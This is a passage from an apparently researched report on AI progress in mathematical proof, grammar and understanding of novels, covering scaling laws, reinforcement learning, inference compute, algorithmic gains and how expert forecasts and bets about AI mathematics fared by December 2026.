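Mathematicians' reactions have been mixed. After the Navier–Stokes result, El Comercio's *Si la IA resuelve por sí sola problemas complejos* (2026) reported talk of an "existential crisis" and the view that the solution showed no leap of creativity. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who independently compiled the Riemann proof, called it "an historic moment". Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand but thought that extracting the ideas would take years. Alpöge described the loss of "a principal guiding light", in a statement quoted by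 Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, but also saw the start of something far greater across science.

For now, people also choose most of the questions. In July, Buzzard called models "abysmal" at proposing questions, because theirs were boring, obviously true or obviously false.

### The attempts that fail

A count of solved problems gives no success rate unless we also know how many problems the model tried. OpenAI's 377 results in October would be far more impressive if the company had tried 400 problems than if it had tried 40,000. Companies can also pick problems that suit their models.

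The published rates of 50 or 60% on First Proof and 2.5% on the 353 Erdős problems are hard to compare, because mathematicians had already solved every First Proof problem, while some of the Erdős problems may need ideas that nobody has had. Both rates also come from older systems than the ones that produced the results of November and December. A recorded failure can go out of date quickly, as Claude's August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis did.

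To measure the failure rate of newer models, testers have to choose the problems and set the rules beforehand, then grade every answer. First Proof planned its second round this way. Gilbert's *First Proof, Second Proof* describes a set date, a 24-hour limit and a requirement that the public be able to repeat the work at a known cost. Experts would meet for two days to grade the proofs as journal referees do, with grades ranging from acceptance without changes to rejection, and would check that each proof cited earlier work correctly.

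## Did larger models close the gaps?

Most of the progress in English grammar seems to have come from larger models trained on more text. Models got better at proofs up to 2025 mainly because developers rewarded them for correct answers and let them work longer on each problem. Several things improved at once before the new theorems of 2026, and outsiders can't separate their effects. The evidence on long stories is too limited to credit any single cause.

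### What "scaling" covers

A developer can give a model more parameters, train it on more text, spend more computation on training, or spend more computation on each answer. People call all of these scaling. The amount of training computation depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. For a standard transformer it is roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

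Developers also find better methods, such as cleaner training text or a more efficient design, that produce more ability from the same computation. These improvements aren't scaling in the strict sense, but new models usually combine them with scaling, so comparing GPT-3 with GPT-5 can't show which change made the difference.

### The scaling law and its correction

Developers measure how badly a model predicts text by its loss, which is the average surprisal of the tokens, usually calculated with natural logarithms. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example "I really like chocolate". If the model assigns "chocolate" a probability of 0.25 after the first three words, that token's loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39.

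In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss falls in a regular way as models grow. With plenty of training text, a model with N parameters has a loss of about

L = (c / N)^0.076

where c is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, which is a fall of 16%. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Loss also fell in this way with more text and more computation.

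Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with a bigger budget should spend most of it on a bigger model. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this advice left models short of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they recommended increasing parameters and text in equal proportion, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two. Their formula has a separate term for each shortage, with D for the number of training tokens:

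L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. By the formula, its limited size added 0.05 to its loss and its limited text added 0.25. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla with about the same amount of computation, but with a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the text. The smaller size raised the loss by 0.03 and the extra text lowered it by 0.09. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most tests.

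### Why falling loss does not predict a skill

Loss is an average over all tokens, and a skill may affect very few of them. Suppose a mystery novel of 100,000 tokens has six suspects and names the culprit once, on the last page. A model that solves the case raises the probability of that name from one sixth to nearly 1. This lowers the loss on that token by 1.79, but the average over the book by only 0.000018. Subject-verb agreement matters in nearly every sentence, so learning it lowers the average far more.

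Steady progress can also look sudden when a task has many steps. If its errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 100-step proof without error 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time.

OpenAI's figures illustrate how hard it is to predict a model's abilities from its loss. In November 2026 the company's chief scientist published its models' losses on unseen text from OpenAI's codebase (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. Someone who knew in 2023 that the probability would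 rise from 40% to 47% could not have worked out that models would then prove new theorems. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

### Training on answers a program can check

A model that only learns to predict text learns to imitate what people wrote. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model according to whether its own attempts succeed. A simple version for mathematics works like this:

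1. The model writes 16 solutions to a problem whose answer the developer knows.
2. A checking program compares each final answer with the known one and gives 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score. If four solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in solutions with positive scores more probable and those in the others less probable.
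5. It repeats this with many thousands of problems.

If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero after the subtraction and the model learns nothing, so the problems must be ones it can sometimes solve. The method also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. This fits the results of spring 2025, when models that did well on final answers wrote poor proofs. To train a model on proofs, a developer can use Lean to check formal proofs or another model to grade proofs written in prose. Lean is far less likely to accept a wrong proof, but someone first has to state the problem in its language.

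OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports that the company used about ten times as much computation for this kind of training as before, and that performance was still clearly improving. o3 did better than its predecessor o1 even when both took the same time and cost the same to run, so longer thinking can't be the only cause of the gain.

### Longer working and more attempts

A developer can also improve a trained model's answers by using more compute at inference. On a qualifying contest for the American mathematics olympiad, each tenfold increase in inference compute raised o1's accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, according to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*.

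The other approach is to make many attempts and keep one that passes a check, as NVIDIA's olympiad system did. How well this works depends heavily on the checker. Suppose NVIDIA's strict rule still accepted 81% of valid proofs and 1% of faulty ones on a harder problem, where only 1% of attempts were valid. Out of 10,000 attempts, it would accept 81 valid proofs and 99 faulty ones, so most of the accepted proofs would be wrong. With Lean as the checker and a correct formal statement, practically all the accepted proofs would be right, and a company could keep making attempts for as long as it could pay for them.

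Early reasoning models seem to have gained little from thinking much longer than they had in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that developers have begun to overcome this limit only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. Tillman expects the largest gains where a model can easily recognize partial progress, as in mathematics, where a model that has proved a lemma can build on it for days.

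### Why stories benefit less

No program can check an explanation of why Elizabeth Bennet changes her mind about Darcy. A model could write 100 explanations, but something would still have to choose among them. Taking the most common answer helps only if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake.

A program can mark answers to some questions about stories, such as whether a claim about the plot is true. Developers can train models on such questions, and *CLIPPER* improved a small model this way. But a person or another model has to write each claim and label it correctly. A model may also reach the correct verdict through a misreading, as happened in more than a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts in the test with invented backstories.

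The earliest reasoning models showed this unevenness. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that human raters preferred a preview of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, data analysis and programming, but preferred GPT-4o for personal writing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that abilities that are harder to check may not have improved as quickly.

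### What helped in each area

The fairest comparisons change only one thing. The table lists some from the tests described earlier. Lower numbers are better in the Latvian test, which measures errors, and higher numbers are better in the others.

| What changed | Model and test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, from 8 to 70 billion | Llama 3.1, errors per 100 Latvian words | 18.5 to 11.3 |
| Parameters, from 30 to 235 billion | Qwen3, questions about novels | 48.8% to 51.8% |
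| Reasoning, from lowest to highest setting | o3-mini, finding plot holes and citing the lines | 52% to 47% |
| Reasoning, from none to highest setting | GPT-5.5, sentences chosen to fool models | −0.07 to 0.18 |
| Program that runs the model | GLM 5.2, 2026 olympiad problems | 20.7 to 32.0 points |

Model size and the amount of training text both mattered for grammar. Larger models did better on minimal pairs, and TildeOpen wrote better Latvian than competing models after training on a more balanced mix of languages. Reasoning can't explain English fluency, since models wrote grammatical English by 2023, before developers released reasoning models. However, reasoning does help some models judge difficult sentences.

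Size alone helped much less with novels. The larger version of Qwen3 had eight times as many parameters as the smaller one and scored three points higher, though many of the books didn't fit in either version's context window, which may have held back the larger one. Longer windows were certainly necessary. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on whole novels, but it differed from earlier models in its window, training text and reasoning, and Google has not published tests that would separate the effects of these changes.

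The evidence on proof is better, at least up to 2025. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores for OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. Their losses before reinforcement learning were almost identical, between 0.902 and 0.904, so better prediction of text can't explain the rise. GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning, had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137, so greater size helped, but reasoning helped more. The index covers much more than mathematics, but Epoch AI found the same jump on an index made only of mathematics tests.

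Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning, long written reasoning and heavier use of inference compute all arrived within a few months, so the index can't show how much each contributed. The timing does support the view that together they sped up progress. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If large-scale training in reasoning caused both changes, Anthropic may have started it later. Others attribute Anthropic's change to its staff using AI to help write code.

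The causes became harder to separate in 2026, when OpenAI's models also began to predict text much better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The famous theorems came during this second period. But OpenAI also set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, and nobody has published what a single agent, or the same number running an older model, would have achieved. The cause of the faster fall in loss is also unknown. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training computation, which would help show whether OpenAI trained on a larger scale or found better methods.

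### How much progress came from better methods?

Kaplan, whose team published the scaling law in 2020, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress (better methods) has been the main source of growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That limit is still about 300 times GPT-3's training computation. A reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the very largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

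Kaplan's statement comes from someone who can see Anthropic's internal data, but outsiders can't check it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made an estimate from public data. They placed 179 models on one scale of capability, C, and related it to the training computation F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of several sizes within three Llama families, because the models in each family were made with the same methods. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the computation adds about 0.39 to C. GPT-4 had a C of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. Closing that gap with the same methods would have taken about 500 times the computation.

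Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing this by k gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so each year a developer could reach the same capability with about a sixth of the training computation needed the year before. The best models gained about 0.55 a year in all, so better methods would account for slightly more than half of that gain.

The estimate is rough, and the yearly gain could be anywhere from 1 to 50 times, depending on which Llama family is used to calculate k and allowing for statistical error. The formula also leaves out inference compute, so if a reasoning model scores higher because it runs for longer, the formula counts the whole gain as coming from better methods. The claim that methods caused half the progress also assumes that every step on the scale is equally large. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability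 has this property.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a more controlled experiment. They combined each year's best public training text, from 2019 to 2025, with each year's public design and training recipe, and trained small models on the combinations. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient overall, a gain of about 1.9 times a year, which is well below the sixfold estimate. But the experiment left out reinforcement learning, and its largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help more in larger runs. Small experiments can therefore miss much of their value.

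Better methods require computation too, because researchers have to train many models to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. On that assumption, a company that gave the same researchers ten times the computation for experiments would progress 2.8 times as fast. So a method that looks like an alternative to scaling may exist because a company scaled up its experiments. Kaplan calls computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

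### Was scaling enough?

Gary Marcus has long argued that making models larger would not be enough to close the gaps. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he objected that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, and that they describe how well models predict words, not how well they comprehend them. He recommended combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules.

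The scaling laws are still useful. Raschka takes OpenAI's figures as evidence that training on text still produces gains. Pachocki argues that newer techniques mostly draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of text. On this view, reinforcement learning works only because the model can already solve some of the problems it practises on, which is consistent with how the training works.

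On a narrow reading, though, Marcus was right. Predicting more text with a bigger network did not by itself make models good at proof, as the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 suggests. Some researchers who believed strongly in scaling have moved toward this view. Lambert (2026) recalls in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that Ilya Sutskever has declared that AI is in an "era of research", in which new ideas matter more.

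The broader claim, that AI would have to move past its heavy dependence on deep learning, has held up much less well. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters of the same kind of neural network. NVIDIA's system won a gold-medal score at the 2026 olympiad with no proof assistant or other symbolic tools. Lean, a symbolic program of the sort Marcus favours, was essential for trusting the longest proofs of 2026, but people could confirm the five-page proof about invariant subspaces without it.

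The dispute over long stories remains open because the comparison that would settle it is missing. A tester could give the same newly published novels and the same inference compute to two versions of one model, from before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. If the later version followed the novels better, skills learned on problems that a program can check would have carried over to a task that no program can mark.

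## How well did experts predict when the gaps would close?

Most experts expected mathematics to remain difficult for AI for much longer than it did. In 2023, AI researchers gave an even chance that a model would solve a famous open problem by 2050, and one did in 2026. Forecasts about novels and films are harder to judge because most of their deadlines haven't passed and nobody has agreed on what would count as success.

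### Forecasts and outcomes

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a smaller one from 2019. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the forecasts from a 2022 tournament of 169 people, who were either experts in their fields or superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* describes a bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the dangers of advanced AI. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes the terms of a bet made by Litt, a mathematician. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* is a prediction market on the top score for a set of research-level mathematics problems.

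| Forecast made | Forecaster | Event | Forecast | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI researchers | AI writes a *New York Times* bestselling novel | even chance by 2034 | not yet due |
| Early 2022 | Christiano | Olympiad gold between 2022 and 2025 | under 8% | happened in July 2025 |
| Early 2022 | Yudkowsky | The same | over 16% | happened in July 2025 |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | happened in July 2025 |
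| 2022 | Experts in the tournament | The same | 8.6% | happened in July 2025 |
| October 2023 | AI researchers | AI matches the best entrants in the Putnam competition | even chance within ten years | likely, but not shown directly |
| October 2023 | AI researchers | AI routinely finds and proves publishable theorems | even chance by 2045 | not clearly met |
| October 2023 | AI researchers | AI solves a long-standing open problem | even chance by 2050 | happened in September 2026 |
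| March 2025 | Litt | AI writes papers as good as the best of 2025, by 2030 | under 25% | not yet due, but Litt expects it |
| Before June 2026 | Manifold traders | 90% or more on FrontierMath Tier 4 by the end of 2026 | 4% | 97.6% in September 2026 |

Litt's percentage follows from the odds of his bet. He risked three dollars to win one, which makes sense only if he gave the event less than a one-in-four chance. Eleven months later, he expected to lose the bet.

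### What AI researchers expected in 2023

Grace and colleagues asked each researcher about four of 39 tasks, so each question got about 250 answers. The researchers estimated when one of the best-funded laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. Half gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the others gave the chances for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The forecast is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

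The forecasts depended heavily on how the question was asked. Respondents asked to name a year saw an even chance that machines would outdo people at every task within 17 years, while those asked to give probabilities put the even chance at 34 years. So the exact years mean little, but the wording can't explain why an open problem that was forecast to take 27 years took three.

That question required AI to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem "without more input from humans". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not count, because experts guided Claude for months. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof probably counts. If a judge rejected it because of the dispute over where its method came from, Claude's solution of the invariant subspace problem would be the next candidate.

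The researchers expected AI to manage another task five years sooner: to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, "including generating the theorems to prove". Models have proved many new theorems, but people still choose most of the questions. AI seems to have done the task the researchers thought was harder, but not yet this one.

Success on one test does not prove that AI would succeed on a similar one. Perfect scores at the 2026 school olympiad make it likely that AI could match the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, but the Putnam also covers university mathematics.

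### The bet on olympiad gold

Christiano and Yudkowsky began their argument in November 2021. The event they settled on was that an AI built before the contest could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in any year from 2022 to 2025, within the contestants' time limits. They staked credibility instead of money, and Christiano measured it in bits:

if AI wins gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky

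if it does not: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano

One bit means that someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano thought a much smaller change would be reasonable, because neither of them had studied the question carefully.

The outcome depended on the bet's exact wording. Christiano and Yudkowsky took their conditions from a public challenge that also required the AI to be open source before the contest began. Neither Google's system nor OpenAI's met this requirement, but Yudkowsky had said in advance that his forecast was only about technical ability. The deadline also caused confusion. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked for the rule to be that the AI had to exist before the 2025 contest. A commenter on the original bet reports that the market closed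 with a "yes" and that Christiano confirmed it.

Christiano had also put the chance that AI would solve the contest's hardest problem at 4%, and Google's and OpenAI's models both failed on that problem in 2025. In 2022, a commenter who had served on the jury of another olympiad explained how an AI could win gold without solving the hardest problem. The commenter wrote that a specialized AI might score 35 points on the 2015 problems without being anywhere near able to solve the last one, which was in combinatorics. Google's and OpenAI's models both scored 35 in 2025, and the problem they failed on was also the last one and in combinatorics.

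An event with an 8% chance happens about one time in twelve, so the olympiad result alone doesn't show that Christiano or the tournament's experts reasoned badly. But the tournament's participants also underestimated AI on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading). Superforecasters had given the four actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. Faster progress in AI makes all four more likely, so they were not independent, and these odds exaggerate the error. Even so, four misses in the same direction are hard to explain as bad luck.

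### FrontierMath Tier 4

When Epoch AI invited mathematicians to a 2025 meeting to finish Tier 4, it called the problems a measure of AI's progress towards autonomous research. The judges would award a prize based partly on which problems they expected AI to take longest to solve. Participants in the project said no mathematician could solve all 50 problems, according to Research in Poland (2025).

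In interviews that Epoch AI published around the time it introduced FrontierMath in late 2024, Richard Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at mathematical research in about ten years. He distrusted claims that AI could never do certain kinds of mathematics, because strong chess players had once said the same about computers and chess. Terence Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years. Neither forecast period has ended, but OpenAI's October 2026 release, in which most results took a single prompt, already counts against Tao's forecast.

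Traders on Manifold thought the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at the end of 2026 would most likely be between 60 and 70%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6%, or 40 of 41 problems. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was 6.25%, by o4-mini, which solved three of the 48 problems that were not public (Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*). GPT-5 Pro later solved six (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

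Part of the rise came from corrections to the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model gets no credit for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong, so some of the earlier scores may have been too low. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on the corrected version, so Astra's score was also a real advance on its predecessor's.

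OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems. That access can't explain Astra's score, because Astra missed one problem in total, so it missed at most one of those OpenAI has not seen.

A nearly perfect score on Tier 4 doesn't mean a model can do research. The test checks only final answers, which a model submits as a short program, and doesn't grade proofs. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attempted 68 open problems that Thomas Bloom considered significant and difficult. It had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean. It solved two, or 3%, and four other models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five in all, at a total cost of over $220,000.

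The Erdős test is harder than finding a proof, because the proof must also be written in Lean. One earlier solution by an OpenAI model took 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Even so, a model can evidently master Tier 4, which was meant to track progress towards autonomous research, and still fail on most of the open problems a leading expert would choose.

### Where Marcus's tasks stand

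No judge seems to have ruled on any of Marcus's tasks. Around the release of GPT-6 Astra, Marcus said that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, according to a post quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*. Brundage doesn't seem to have published a recent verdict. In an early snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. They also gave AI a 99% chance of completing the novel task and a 90% chance of completing the proof task before 2030. These forecasts are compatible because, for Brundage to win, AI must complete by the end of 2027 eight of the ten tasks, including some at the level of a Nobel or a Pulitzer.

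The task about novels is still unresolved. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 80% of difficult questions about whole books in 2025, but the books were not new, and 80% is too low to count as "reliably". OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of retrieving the right one of eight similar items from texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Earlier models lacked this skill with long stories, so such a large improvement makes success more likely. But a model that can find a quarrel in chapter 12 may still be unable to explain what caused it.

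The published evidence on films is weaker, although Marcus listed following a film as the easiest of the original five tasks for most people. Gemini 3 Flash answered 61% of questions about old Hollywood films correctly, while people answered roughly 80% correctly. The bet also requires AI to know when to laugh and to summarize the film without spoilers, which that test didn't cover. Stronger models may do much better, but researchers need to test them on new films.

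Models have not yet passed the proof task either. Olympiad medals and the Riemann proof don't count, because the task is to translate other people's proofs. The closest test produced 13 fully faithful papers out of 20, all from one field, but the bet requires 20 out of 20 from different fields. Marcus and Brundage allow a million dollars and ten person-weeks, or $50,000 and half a week of work per paper, which is far more money for computing than one project on economics papers needed. A stronger model with that much money for checking its translations might well pass before the end of 2027.

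### Did the critics move the goalposts?

Defenders of language models often complain that critics name a test, see a model pass it and then decide that the test never mattered. Critics answer that a test the model passed can turn out to have been a poor measure. Both happen, and one can often tell which by comparing what a critic said before and after the result.

Marcus has made his challenge harder in one way and easier in another, both times when no model had passed. Two years after his offer to Musk, he made it harder by adding that a single system must do three of the five tasks, though "general" intelligence arguably implied this already. He also amended the proof task to exclude papers that rest on unformalized mathematics, which made it easier.

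Dentella, Günther and Leivada used 80 sentences to test models' grammar in 2023. After a retest favoured the models, the three linguists unfairly asked for a probability cut-off that even a model with perfect grammar would fail to meet. They accepted GPT-4's high score but objected that it might have seen the sentences in training, which was reasonable because new sentences could settle the question. By 2026 new sentences had largely settled it, at least for ordinary errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged nearly all of them correctly when they were newly written and nobody had selected them for difficulty. Someone who now cited only its poor score on sentences chosen to fool models would be changing the standard after models had met it.

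After language models from Google and OpenAI reached gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Epoch AI argued that the problems had been too easy to show much. It had given the same warning before the contest. Its article *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* said that even a gold medal for Google's specialized system AlphaProof "might tell us nothing", because the problems might reward brute force over creativity. But the article also treated a medal for a language model as a sign of improvement. By that earlier standard, the result meant more than Epoch AI's later headline suggested.

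### Were the forecasts always too late?

Nearly all the forecasts about mathematics whose dates have passed were too pessimistic about AI. Experts weren't pessimistic about technology in general. In the same tournament, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Some forecasts also expected AI to improve faster than it did. Musk, for example, predicted that it would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025.

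Checking long-range forecasts now can reveal only those that were too late, even if forecasters are unbiased. If someone forecast an event for 2045, we know by 2026 that the date was too late if the event has already happened, but we can't know that it was too early until 2045. The deadline for the olympiad forecasts has passed, so they are better evidence that forecasters underestimated progress than the survey's dates are.

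Forecasts about stories are difficult to score even after the deadline. The survey asked when AI would write a story "good enough" for the bestseller list, but sales also depend on publicity and the author's name. Researchers had little evidence to use when they answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that the year by which they gave AI an even chance moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 survey. A forecaster who checked some personal predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* had a similar difficulty. One prediction was that, at the end of 2026, AI would probably still be unable to make a text adventure that the forecaster considered as good as a particular classic, which nobody else can verify. Another, about the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad, could be checked with just a graded proof.

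Reading is easier to score than writing if someone fixes the test in advance. The tournament could settle its question about QuALITY because that benchmark has set passages and multiple-choice answers, but its passages are far shorter than a novel. Marcus's task could be scored in the same way if someone chose 20 novels on the day they came out, had several readers write and answer questions about each, and required the model to match the readers' accuracy. Until the two sides agree on a test like this, Brundage could call a model that answers 90% of such questions correctly a success while Marcus calls it a failure.
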